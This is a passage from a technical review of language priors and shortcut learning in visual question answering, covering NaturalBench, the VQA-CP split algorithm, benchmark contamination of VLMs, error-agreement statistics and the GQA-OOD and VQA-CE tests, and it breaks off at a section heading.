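Nearly all the failures of the better models come from giving the same answer for both images. o3 is wrong about both images on only about 1% of questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B on about 3%. When these models give different answers for the two images, both answers are almost always correct.

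A further test suggests that the models often extract the relevant information but don't give it enough weight. NaturalBench compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers, and moved the cutoff between them so that the model had to answer differently for the two images. GPT-4o's question score rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and that of LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, from 38.6% to 86.2%. The image had usually shifted the probabilities the right way, but too little to change the answer. The adjusted scores aren't a fair measure of ability, because the adjustment relies on knowing that the answers differ. Guessing under the same rule would score 50%.

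Not all of the repetition comes from a language prior, either. Many of the models favor "yes" on yes/no questions and option "B" on multiple-choice ones. A preference for the letter B has little to do with what the question asks, so it differs from the knowledge of likely answers that models learned from VQA v1. The pair score penalizes this preference as much as a language prior.

The scores of individual open models also vary a good deal between studies. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence*, found that NaturalBench's released training and test portions share 406 images, and they tested models only on pairs whose images never appear in training. InternVL3.5-8B got 31.1% of groups fully right in their test and 18.2% in Gu and colleagues' test. Gu and colleagues ranked Qwen2.5-VL-7B first, Qwen3-VL-8B second and InternVL3.5-8B third, while Zhang, Zhou and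 colleagues found the reverse order. The two studies used different items, and differences in prompting may also have contributed. Gaps of a few points between models of this size are therefore weak evidence of which model makes better use of the image.

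## Splitting the data so that common answers change between training and test

Pairing images left some of the language prior in VQA v2. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues rearranged the data to stop models from benefiting from the remaining prior. Their splits, called VQA-CP for "VQA under Changing Priors", reuse the images, questions and answers of VQA v1 and v2 but divide them differently between training and test. For "What sport" questions in VQA-CP v2, the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set.

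### How the algorithm divides the questions

The procedure starts by merging the training and validation questions of the original dataset. It can't use the original test questions because their answers aren't public. It then groups questions that have the same question type and the same correct answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into the same group only if they have the same answer, such as "white".

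The algorithm never divides a group. It goes through the groups in turn and does the following:

1. If the group has no place yet, the algorithm puts it in the test set. If the group is already in training, it stays there.
2. The algorithm lists the words that occur in the test groups but not yet in any training group, counting the words of the question type and of the answer.
3. Among the groups without a place, it finds the one that covers the most words on this list and puts that group in training.
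4. Once the test set holds about a third of the data, the algorithm stops and puts all the remaining groups in training.

The method is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice available at each step and never revises an earlier one. Steps 2 and 3 keep the test fair, since a model can hardly produce an answer that is missing from its training data. In VQA-CP v2, about 99% of the content words in test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. The training set has about 438,000 questions and the test set about 220,000.

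The algorithm allows the same image to appear in both training and test. The training questions use about 121,000 images and the test questions about 98,000, out of roughly 123,000 in the merged data. Nearly every test image therefore also appears in training, with different questions, so unfamiliar images can't explain low test scores.

### A small split by hand

Suppose there are six groups of 100 questions each, and the algorithm takes them in the order shown. For simplicity, the example ignores the words "what", "is", "are" and "how".

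| Group | Question begins | Answer | Placed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What color is" | "white" | test |
| 2 | "What color are" | "white" | training |
| 3 | "What color are" | "black" | test |
| 4 | "What color is" | "black" | training |
| 5 | "How many" | "2" | training |
| 6 | "How many" | "3" | training |

Group 1 goes to the test set, so the training set must now include the words "color" and "white". Group 2 has both, while groups 3 and 4 have only "color", so group 2 goes to training. The algorithm then skips group 2, which is already assigned, and puts group 3 in the test set. Training already has "color" but lacks "black", so group 4, which has "black", goes to training. The test set now holds 200 of the 600 questions, so the algorithm stops adding to it and puts groups 5 and 6 in training.

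In a simplified split, every "What color is" question has the answer "black" in training and "white" in the test, and the answers are swapped for "What color are". A model that learned the usual answer for each question type would get every test question wrong, even though both colors occur in its training data. The real datasets have far more groups, and question types such as "How many" appear in both training and test.

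As a side effect, the training answers in the example have become uniform within each color question type. The same happens in the real data when the "yes" group of a yes/no question type goes to the test set and the "no" group goes to training. For such question types, VQA-CP v2 undoes the balancing of VQA v2 and gives the model a stronger prior to learn. In VQA-CP v1, the usual answer to "Is there a" questions is "no" in training, but the correct answer in the test set is "yes". All the models that Agrawal, Batra and colleagues tested dropped by about 70% on these questions.

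### Why the usual answer doesn't score zero

A baseline that gives the most common training answer for each question type scores 8.8% on VQA-CP v2, even though it should always be wrong because no group is in both training and test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues attribute this score to disagreement among the annotators. The algorithm groups questions by a single correct answer, but the VQA metric also gives partial credit for minority answers, so a model that answers "no" to a question in a "yes" group can still earn some points.

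The baseline scores 19.4% on yes/no questions, 11.7% on number questions and 2.4% on the rest, which fits this explanation. A person who disagrees about a yes/no question nearly always gives the other answer, but when people disagree about what is on a table, their answers are spread over many phrases, and a baseline is unlikely to match any of them.

### What happened to the early models

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues trained each model on VQA v2 and tested it on the validation set, then trained it again on VQA-CP v2 and tested it there. The table gives percent accuracy, and the last three columns split the VQA-CP v2 score by answer type.

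| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Fall in points | CP: yes/no | CP: number | CP: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer for the question type | 32.1 | 8.8 | 23.3 | 19.4 | 11.7 | 2.4 |
| Question-only LSTM | 43.0 | 16.0 | 27.1 | 35.1 | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| LSTM with the image | 51.6 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 34.3 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| NMN | 51.6 | 27.5 | 24.2 | 38.9 | 11.9 | 25.7 |
| SAN | 52.0 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 11.1 | 21.7 |
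| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 | 12.0 | 40.6 |

Part of each fall comes from a change in the mix of question types rather than from priors. Judging from the scores, yes/no questions make up about 38% of the VQA v2 validation set but only 29% of the VQA-CP v2 test set. Yes/no questions are the easiest, so this change would lower MCB's score by about 2.5 points even if its accuracy on each kind of question stayed the same. It does not explain the other 21 points or so of MCB's fall.

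The yes/no scores are the clearest sign that the models learned the training prior. Guessing at random would score at least about 50%, but all five models score between 34% and 41%. Weak vision alone would bring a model down to chance, so a model that scores below chance must be systematically favoring the wrong answer.

On number questions, all five models score between 11% and 12%, compared with 31% to 37% on VQA v2. The baseline that gives the most common answer for the question type scores 11.7%, so the models could have got these scores without counting anything.

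On the remaining questions, however, MCB scores 40.6%, down from 51.8% on VQA v2, while the question-only LSTM scores 7.1%. MCB must therefore be using the image on many of these questions. Across all questions, its lead over the question-only LSTM is larger on VQA-CP v2 (20.4 points) than on VQA v2 (16.7 points).

The ranking of the families also changes. SAN, the attention model, is slightly ahead of NMN, the module network, on VQA v2, but NMN leads by 2.5 points on VQA-CP v2. It also overtakes SAN on VQA-CP v1, where it scores 29.6% against 26.9%. This might suggest that a modular design protects against priors, but the evidence is thin. When Agrawal, Batra and colleagues made four versions of the VQA-CP v2 split with different random seeds, SAN's score ranged from 22.7% to 26.1%. (GVQA, their own model designed to resist priors, beat SAN on all four.)

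Two later implementations of SAN differ by far more than the original SAN and NMN did. On VQA-CP v2, *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) reports 33.2% for its own version, while Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023) report 40.7% in *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*. Stronger image features are a likely reason, since the 2023 version also scores about 11 points more than the original SAN on VQA v2.

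### Later families and pretrained transformers

Peng and colleagues compared five models that use the image: SAN; UpDn, which applies attention to objects found by a detector; BAN and MCAN, which use more elaborate forms of attention; and LXMERT, a pretrained transformer. These models score 63% to 69% on VQA v2 and 41% to 44% on VQA-CP v2. Each model's score falls by 22 to 25 points, and the question-only model's falls by 24, so the families differ little by this measure.

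The study also found that the prior lies partly in the words after a question's opening. When Peng and colleagues trained models on questions with the opening words removed and tested them on full questions, the question-only model's score on VQA-CP v2 rose from 21.4% to 24.9% and LXMERT's from 41.0% to 43.6%. They suggest that models that never learned the question types were less affected when the answers for each type changed. However, LXMERT's score on VQA v2 fell by ten points, and BAN and MCAN did much worse on both datasets.

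Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, tested versions of two pretrained transformers, ViLBERT and ALBEF. Some versions were not pretrained on captioned images, but all started from BERT, a pretrained language model. Some versions of ALBEF chose answers from a fixed list, while others generated them word by word.

| Model | Images in pretraining | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) | Fall in points |
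|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT, choosing | none | 66.7 | 42.5 | 24.2 |
| ViLBERT, choosing | 3 million | 67.0 | 42.9 | 24.1 |
| ALBEF, choosing | none | 64.0 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| ALBEF, choosing | 4 million | 70.0 | 44.4 | 25.6 |
| ALBEF, choosing | 14 million | 70.3 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| ALBEF, generating | none | 61.4 | 36.6 | 24.8 |
| ALBEF, generating | 4 million | 71.0 | 49.2 | 21.8 |
| ALBEF, generating | 14 million | 72.1 | 49.6 | 22.5 |

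The best model scores about 13 points more than MCB on VQA-CP v2 and about 12 more on VQA v2, so its accuracy drops nearly as much as MCB's between the two datasets. Li, Gan and Liu (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, found a similar drop with UNITER, another pretrained transformer. The smaller version fell from 72.7% on VQA v2 to 46.9% on VQA-CP v2, and the larger one from 73.8% to 51.0%.

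Whether pretraining helps models that choose from a list to generalize depends on the measure. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues concluded that it does not seem to, because it didn't reduce the fall in score from VQA v2 to VQA-CP v2. But pretraining on 4 million images raised the VQA-CP v2 score of the choosing ALBEF by 4.3 points, and the fall grew only because the VQA v2 score rose more, by 6 points. For the generating ALBEF, the same pretraining added 12.6 points on VQA-CP v2 and 9.6 on VQA v2, so it helped by either measure. Going from 4 million to 14 million images added less than a point on VQA-CP v2.

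Generating answers improved ALBEF's score on VQA-CP v2 only when the model was pretrained. The version that generated answers scored 3.5 points lower than the classifier version without pretraining, but more than 4 points higher with it. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a pretrained decoder already connects words such as "red" with how red things look, whereas a classifier has to learn each answer from scratch from the skewed training data.

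Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues also included CF-VQA, a method for removing the influence of the question, and their table lists it at 53.6% on VQA v2 and 63.5% on VQA-CP. The columns are evidently swapped, since *Counterfactual VQA*, which introduced the method, reports 63.5% on VQA v2 and 53.6% on VQA-CP v2, a fall of ten points.

### Testing on a different dataset

VQA-CP changes which answers are common for each question type between training and test, and keeps most other things the same. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues also tried a broader change, training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. They used VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz. GQA's questions are generated from templates, and many require several steps of reasoning. Visual Genome has no yes/no questions. VizWiz consists of photographs and spoken questions from visually impaired people, and 28% of its questions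 are unanswerable, often because the picture is blurred or doesn't show the object. The table shows the accuracy of the version of ALBEF that generates answers, pretrained on 14 million images.

| Trained on | Tested on VQA v2 (%) | GQA (%) | Visual Genome (%) | VizWiz (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 19.8 |
| GQA | 50.3 | 64.2 | 22.8 | 12.5 |
| Visual Genome | 33.4 | 23.6 | 44.6 | 12.3 |
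| VizWiz | 34.4 | 22.8 | 9.1 | 47.1 |

On each dataset, the model trained on that dataset does best. Training on VQA v2 transfers better than training on any other dataset, although Visual Genome has more questions. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues concluded that the models mostly learn to solve a particular benchmark rather than answer questions about images in general.

Language priors explain some of the accuracy lost when a model is trained on one dataset and tested on another. A ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 often answered "2" to Visual Genome questions whose answer was "1". When trained on Visual Genome, it sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing for protection, although the skateboarder wore no protective gear. The generative version of ALBEF tended to lose more accuracy on answers that were rarer in the new training set than in the test dataset's own training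 set, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.55.

But other causes also lower accuracy when a model is tested on a different dataset. A model that chooses from the common answers of VQA v2 can score at most 43.6% on VizWiz, because the other correct answers are not on its list. Even on GQA questions whose answers are on both datasets' lists, ViLBERT scored 63.1% when trained on GQA and 48.5% when trained on VQA v2. The wording of questions matters too. In VQA v2, the answer "chair" mostly goes with questions about what someone is sitting on, while GQA asks what kind of furniture something is. ViLBERT's accuracy on "chair" fell from 48% to 38% between the two.

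Some of the drop in accuracy between datasets came from exact matching, which rejected correct answers. Human judges accepted many of these answers, such as "table" in place of "on table", which in one case raised accuracy by 33.5 points. Human judging usually raised accuracy more when the training and test datasets differed, because a model learns the expected format of answers from its training set. Accuracy was still lower across datasets after this correction. A drop between datasets is therefore good evidence that a model will perform worse in a new setting, but it is weaker evidence about language priors than a drop on VQA-CP.

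### What a fall in accuracy shows about the image

Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues concluded from the VQA-CP results that pretrained models still overfit to the answer priors in their training data and lack sufficient visual grounding. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) likewise presents VQA-CP as a diagnostic test for shortcuts. However, a fall in accuracy alone does not show that a model is ignoring the image.

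The early results already count against that inference. The baseline that gives the most common answer for each question type never uses the image, and its score falls by 23.3 points. MCB's score falls by almost the same amount, 23.4 points, even though it uses the image a good deal, so the size of the fall doesn't distinguish the two.

There is also a more basic problem, which is that a model can use the image exactly as it should and still lose accuracy. Suppose that in training, white plates are four times as common as black ones. A dim photograph then provides evidence of 2:1 in favor of black, meaning that a black plate would look like this twice as often as a white one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

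white : black = (4 × 1) : (1 × 2) = 2 : 1.

"White" is the better answer. Now reverse the prior, so that black plates are four times as common, and keep the photograph the same:

white : black = (1 × 1) : (4 × 2) = 1 : 8.

In the test set, "black" is the right answer eight times for every time it is wrong. A model that learned the prior from the training set still answers "white", because nothing in the photograph shows that the prior has changed.

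To extend the example to accuracy over many photographs, suppose each plate looks either dark or light. In dim photographs, two-thirds of black plates look dark and two-thirds of white plates look light. In clear photographs, nine-tenths of each do. The table gives the accuracy of three ways of answering under the training prior of 4:1 for white and under the reversed prior.

| Way of answering | Dim, same prior (%) | Dim, reversed (%) | Clear, same prior (%) | Clear, reversed (%) |
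|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "white" | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighs the image and the training prior by Bayes' rule | 80 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Uses the image alone | 67 | 67 | 90 | 90 |

With dim photographs, the model that weighs everything correctly falls from 80% to 20% accuracy, just like the model that ignores the image. The two differ only in their probabilities. The ideal model gives "white" odds of 2:1 when the plate looks dark and 8:1 when it looks light, so it answers "white" either way. Using the image alone would be the safest policy if the prior might reverse, but it lowers accuracy by 13 points if the prior stays the same.

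With clear photographs, the 9:1 evidence outweighs the 4:1 prior, so the ideal model's accuracy doesn't fall at all. A fall therefore shows that a model either got evidence from the image that was too weak to overcome the prior it had learned, or gave that evidence too little weight, but accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two.

VQA-CP is more extreme than this example because it moves whole groups of questions to the test set. If every "What color is" question with the answer "white" is in the test set, the prior for "white" on that question type is zero, which is far worse than odds of 4:1 against. Taken literally, Bayes' rule then gives "white" no chance, however clear the picture. A model can answer these questions correctly only by using what it learned about white things from other question types. VQA-CP therefore partly tests whether a model can give a familiar answer to a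 question type that never had that answer in training.

The skewed training data also make the image less useful to learn from, as with the "Is there a clock" questions in VQA v1. The image is more useful when the same architecture is trained on VQA v2. A low score on VQA-CP therefore reflects training on heavily skewed data, and the same architecture may behave better after ordinary training.

### Whether following the prior is a fault

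Agrawal, Batra and colleagues argue that a model that answers for the right reasons should recognize black at test time even if "white" was the most common answer in training. Most photographs in these datasets are clear enough for this, since people do well on VQA v1 when they see the image. Developers can also rarely be sure that users will ask about the same mix of things as the annotators did.

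A model's only information about future questions is its training data, and VQA-CP deliberately makes that data misleading. When the test resembles the training data, a model that discards the prior gives more wrong answers on unclear images than one that keeps it. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues accept this and suggest that future models should fall back on knowledge such as the fact that skies are usually blue when they are unsure what the image shows.

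The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because both imply that a model should follow the image when it is clear, and the prior when the image is unclear and the prior can be trusted. VQA-CP averages over clear and unclear images, so a single score can't measure how far a model departs from that rule. The yes/no results come closest to showing a real fault, since many of these questions are easy for people and the early models did worse than chance. But those results are partly due to training data in which some question types nearly always had the same answer.

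### Why the split doesn't carry over to current VLMs

VQA-CP works only if the researcher controls the model's training data. The test questions come from the public training and validation sets of VQA v1 and v2. A VLM trained on either dataset has already learned from many of the test questions and their answers, and it has learned the original prior instead of the altered one. For many VLMs, only the developer can check whether this happened. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe the pretraining data of such models as web-scale and opaque, so researchers can only look for overlap afterwards. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues note that it is hard even to define what is out of distribution for a model with so much training data.

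*FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this kind of test can go wrong. The VLM PaliGemma-3B, fine-tuned on the VQA v2 training set, scored 86.3% on VQA v2 validation and 86.2% on the VQA-CP test, without the drop of more than 20 points seen in earlier models.

This is not evidence that PaliGemma resists language priors. The model never trained on the VQA-CP training set, so its prior did not conflict with the test set. About two-thirds of the merged questions come from the VQA v2 training set, so if the algorithm drew on both sources in proportion to their size, PaliGemma had already trained on about two-thirds of the test questions. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, report the same scores and add that PaliGemma's pretraining included VQA tasks. Before any fine-tuning, PaliGemma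 scored 54.4% on VQA v2 and 54.3% on VQA-CP v2.

Their other measurements also show that, for a model trained on VQA v2, the VQA-CP v2 test set is more of the same data. They calculated how far each test set lies from the VQA v2 training set in the model's combined internal representations of image and question. The distance was 34.8 for both VQA v2 validation and VQA-CP v2, compared with 45.7 for TextVQA, a dataset about reading text in images.

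A proper version of the experiment would fine-tune one copy of a VLM on the VQA-CP training set and another on an ordinary split, then compare the two. The VLM would need to be one whose pretraining data is known to exclude the VQA answers. ALBEF came close to meeting this condition. Its pretraining data included captioned COCO images, many of which are also in the test set, but not the VQA questions and answers.

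Recent work on VQA-CP has mostly continued to use small models that researchers can train from a known starting point. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a best score of 71.3% on VQA-CP v2, using LXMERT. For VLMs, researchers have moved to other designs. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on small sets of 440 images, each with 100 held-out test items. This design controls the fine-tuning data but not what the model learned earlier. Because the test sets are so small, the paper relies on the overall pattern rather than on individual scores.

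Other benchmarks don't use a training set. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) uses images for which the correct answer is unexpected, and *VTK-Bench* (2026), which cites VQA-CP as background, aims to separate the effects of the image, added text and the language prior. These tests change the image instead of the training data, so researchers can use them on a VLM without knowing what it was trained on.

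## Checking whether different model families make the same mistakes

The five models that Peng and colleagues compared lost similar amounts of accuracy on VQA-CP v2, but that doesn't show they get the same questions wrong. One model might lose most of its accuracy on questions about color and another on questions about sports. To find out, researchers have to compare the models' answers question by question.

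### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest comparison counts the questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. High accuracy inflates this count. If two models are each right 95% of the time, both must be right on at least 90% of questions, even if they never fail on the same one. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models and people, notes that such raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy.

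Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Kappa compares this with the observed agreement, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, 1 means complete agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

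Suppose two models are each right on 60% of questions. By chance, both would be right on 36% and both wrong on 16%, so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. Both models are then wrong on 30% of the questions, nearly twice the 16% expected by chance.

Kappa can't reach 1 when two models' accuracies differ. A model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time can agree on at most 80% of questions. They would agree on 56% by chance, so their kappa can't exceed 0.55. An old attention network and a pretrained transformer may therefore have a low kappa simply because the transformer is more accurate.

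A positive kappa may also mean only that some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model gets 90% of the questions right in an easy half and 30% right in a hard half, where images might be blurred or answers disputed. Even if the models err independently within each half, they agree on 70% of questions overall, and kappa is 0.38. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat consistent errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two systems use the same strategy.

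### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Two models giving the same wrong answer is a stronger sign of a common cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, where random wrong choices would match a third of the time. The vision-language model Llama 3.2 90B gave the same answer as the related text-only Llama 3.1 70B in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. Matches were more common when two models shared a developer or base architecture, were similar in size, or were both more accurate.

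If two models are both wrong on a yes/no question, they have almost always given the same wrong answer, so checking whether their wrong answers match adds nothing. On open questions, differences in wording can hide agreement. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) found that VLMs repeat their mistakes in VQA, but in synonyms and paraphrases that exact matching misses.

A model doesn't always repeat its own mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six VLMs three times each on a path-following task with 300 images, where each answer is a sequence of eight colors. Kappa between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time. Two different models that matched this often would be about as similar as two runs of the same model, though the figures for short VQA answers would probably differ.

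Two models can give the same wrong answer because they misread the picture in the same way, rather than because of a language prior. A prior is a more likely explanation if that answer is also the most common one for the question in the training data, or the one a model gives without seeing the picture.

### Direct comparisons of VQA models

There is little direct evidence on whether different VQA architectures make the same errors. No study appears to report kappa or how often two models give the same wrong answer for the early families, such as CNN+LSTM models, attention networks, module networks and MCB, although a few studies come close.

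Terao, Tamaki and colleagues (2020), in *Which visual questions are difficult to answer?*, compared nine models, mostly attention networks such as UpDn, BAN and MCAN, on VQA v2. They trained three versions of one model, giving one only the question, one only the image and one both. They sorted the 214,354 validation questions into ten clusters according to how uncertain each version was. All nine models did poorly on the same clusters. The models scored 83% to 86% on the easiest cluster and 9% to 12% on the hardest.

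In the four hardest clusters, the models failed on the same questions but tended to give different answers. In several of the easier clusters, all nine models gave an identical answer to almost half the questions. If a strong shared prior had caused the failures in the hardest clusters, the models should have converged on the usual answer. The question-only version was also very uncertain in the hardest cluster, which suggests that many questions there have no usual answer.

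A shared error can come from the image. One of the hard questions is "What is this item?", about a photograph of a book open at pictures of vehicles. At least five of the nine models answered "plane" or "airplane", while the question-only version answered "vase".

Terao and colleagues did not correct agreement for chance or separate shared wrong answers from shared right ones, but their cluster scores allow a rough estimate of how much agreement comes from question difficulty alone. If UpDn and the larger MCAN erred independently within each cluster, with each VQA score taken as the probability of a correct answer, their kappa would still be about 0.24. A kappa of that size between VQA models would therefore be weak evidence that they share anything beyond difficulty with the same questions.

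In an older test, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh found a difference between the early families. They measured how far each test item lay from the most similar training items in the model's combined representation of image and question. Accuracy fell with distance for the CNN+LSTM and the attention model (correlations of −0.41 and −0.42), but for MCB the correlation was only −0.14 and not significant. Distance alone predicted about 67% of the first two models' mistakes and 55% of MCB's, so MCB's errors seem less tied to unfamiliar inputs. But because each model has its own representation, the test can't show whether any two of them failed on the same questions.

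The largest direct measurement is *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 current VLMs from eight product lines, such as Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and Molmo, and correlated their scores question by question.

| Dataset | Average correlation within a line | Average correlation between lines |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| TextVQA | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| GQA | 0.73 | 0.58 |

This correlation equals kappa when two models are equally accurate and their answers are scored only as right or wrong. It only approximates kappa here, because VQA v2 gives partial credit and the models' accuracies on it range from 60% to 86%. Even so, the correlations between lines are well above zero. On VQA v2, all 17 models were right on 42% of the questions and all were wrong on 1.1%. On another 2.5%, the most accurate model was right but a weighted vote chose a wrong answer, which generally requires several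 models to give the same wrong answer.

The higher correlation within a line could come from shared training data as well as shared design. Three of the five Qwen2.5-VL models are fine-tuned 7B versions, so some pairs are closely related. All 17 models are VLMs, so the study doesn't show whether VLMs fail on the same questions as a module network or an older attention model.

### Scoring rare answers separately

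Few studies compare model families directly, so most of the evidence comes from tests that check whether each model makes a particular kind of mistake. Unlike VQA-CP, the two main tests of this kind don't require retraining. A researcher can score a model trained on the ordinary data separately on questions where relying on a learned shortcut would produce the wrong answer.

The first test, GQA-OOD, comes from *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020). It groups validation and test questions from GQA by type and subject, so questions about the color of roses are in a different group from those about the color of violets. It keeps only groups with an uneven spread of answers. An answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group.

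Suppose the answers to 100 questions about the color of a rose are "red" 70 times, "pink" 20 times, "white" 6 times and "yellow" 4 times. The average count per answer is 25, so the cutoff is 30. "Red" is therefore common and the other three answers are rare. In questions about the color of violets, "red" might well be a rare answer.

The table gives accuracy on 1,733 test questions with common answers and 1,063 with rare ones. MMN combines a module network with a transformer.

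| Model | Common answers (%) | Rare answers (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | 24.1 | 17.8 | 6.3 |
| Question-only LSTM | 34.8 | 24.0 | 10.8 |
| UpDn | 49.1 | 42.1 | 7.0 |
| BAN | 51.9 | 47.2 | 4.7 |
| MCAN | 53.4 | 46.5 | 6.9 |
| MMN | 55.5 | 48.0 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 | 7.9 |

(The "usual answer" baseline gets some rare answers right probably because it uses the most common answer for a broader group of questions.)

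Every model does worse on rare answers, but those that use the image lose less than the question-only LSTM. MMN's module-based design doesn't seem to help. It scores 59.6% on the full GQA test, the same as LXMERT, and slightly lower than LXMERT on rare answers. BAN loses the least, though its scores vary by 0.5 to 1 point between training runs.

The cutoff of 1.2 is generous, since it counts some answers that are slightly more common than average as rare. With stricter cutoffs, accuracy on rare answers falls to about 30 points below the overall score. The errors also tend toward the prior. When the correct answer was rare, LXMERT gave one of the group's common answers 25% of the time, and this rose to 42% with a cutoff of 0.3. Kervadec and colleagues found similar behavior in the other models. This is better evidence of a shared tendency than the accuracy gap, because it reflects which answers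 the models gave and not only whether they were wrong. It doesn't show that the models made these mistakes on the same questions.

### Testing models where simple rules fail

A model can also take shortcuts that involve the image. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for such shortcuts in VQA v2 and built a test called VQA-CE (VQA-CounterExamples). One shortcut they found is the rule that if a question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis". The rule is right for 98% of the 667 training questions it covers and 99% of the 291 validation questions. One exception is the question "What sport field is in the background?", asked about a picture with a racket in it. The correct answer is "soccer", but UpDn and ViLBERT answered "tennis", and a question-only model answered "baseball".

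Dancette and colleagues found the rules as follows:

1. An object detector labels the objects in each training image.
2. A program reduces each training example to a list of the words in the question, the detected objects and the answer. Word order and the positions of objects are lost.
3. A mining algorithm finds combinations of these items that occur together in at least about eight examples.
4. The program turns each combination that includes an answer into a rule, with the words and objects as the condition and the answer as the prediction.
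5. It discards rules that are right less than 30% of the time. If two rules have the same condition, it keeps the more accurate one. It also drops a rule that adds conditions to another rule with the same answer but is less accurate.

This left about 1.12 million rules, more than twice the number of training examples, because many rules overlap. About 90% combine words and objects, while about 50,000 use only words and 77,000 use only objects. To test how well the rules alone could answer questions, Dancette and colleagues combined the best ones into a classifier in which matching rules vote. It scored 42.3% on the validation set, close to the 44.1% of a question-only neural network.

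They then divided the validation set. For 147,681 questions, at least one matching rule gives the correct answer. The counterexamples are the 63,298 questions for which every matching rule is wrong. Another 3,375 questions match no rule, so the test excludes them.

| Model | All questions (%) | A rule is right (%) | All rules are wrong (%) | Fall from the first column to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
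| Question-only | 44.1 | 58.6 | 11.6 | 32.5 |
| SAN | 55.6 | 68.5 | 26.6 | 29.0 |
| UpDn | 63.5 | 76.7 | 33.9 | 29.6 |
| BLOCK | 63.9 | 77.7 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| ViLBERT | 67.8 | 80.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 |

BLOCK uses the same kind of object features as UpDn but merges them with the question in a more elaborate way. Its small lead comes entirely from questions on which a rule works, and it does a point worse than UpDn on the counterexamples. ViLBERT does better than the others on both sets. (Debiasing methods changed UpDn's counterexample score by less than two points.)

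Dancette and colleagues concluded from the drops in accuracy that all these models exploit shortcuts. This evidence is weakened because the counterexamples include few yes/no questions and would be harder for any model. But that can't fully explain the drops. UpDn scored only 34% on the counterexamples, whereas in Terao and colleagues' tests it scored 44% on number questions and 56% on questions that were neither yes/no nor number questions.

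Some of the counterexamples also come from object detector mistakes, such as labeling a scooter as a skateboard. When Dancette and colleagues replaced the detected objects with COCO's labels, the four models' drops shrank to between 24 and 27 points. They checked some counterexamples by hand and found that only a minority were ambiguous or had wrong answers.

For a more direct comparison, they calculated how often each model gave a rule's answer on the validation questions that matched the rule. Among the rules with the highest rates, they list 11 for which both UpDn and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer every time. One predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It is wrong on four of the 31 questions it covers. Both models answered "skateboarding" to all 31, while the question-only model never did.

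The 11 rules cover 142 validation cases and are wrong in about 25. In those 25, two quite different architectures gave the same wrong answer, which a simple rule predicts. But Dancette and colleagues picked these rules because the models followed them, so the cases can't show how common such agreement is across the 63,298 counterexamples. There is also little evidence for some of the rules. The one that predicts "tennis racket" covers only three validation questions.

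The question-only model often answers differently, so many of these errors don't come from language priors in the sense of P(A|Q). UpDn and ViLBERT evidently use the image to detect the skateboard, but then don't check what the question asks about it. *Inverse Visual Question Answering* (2018) had reached a similar conclusion by taking an image and an answer and searching for all the questions that would lead a model to give that answer. Every model it compared relied too much on things that often occur together, although its examples come from only three image-answer pairs.

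### Why the families might converge

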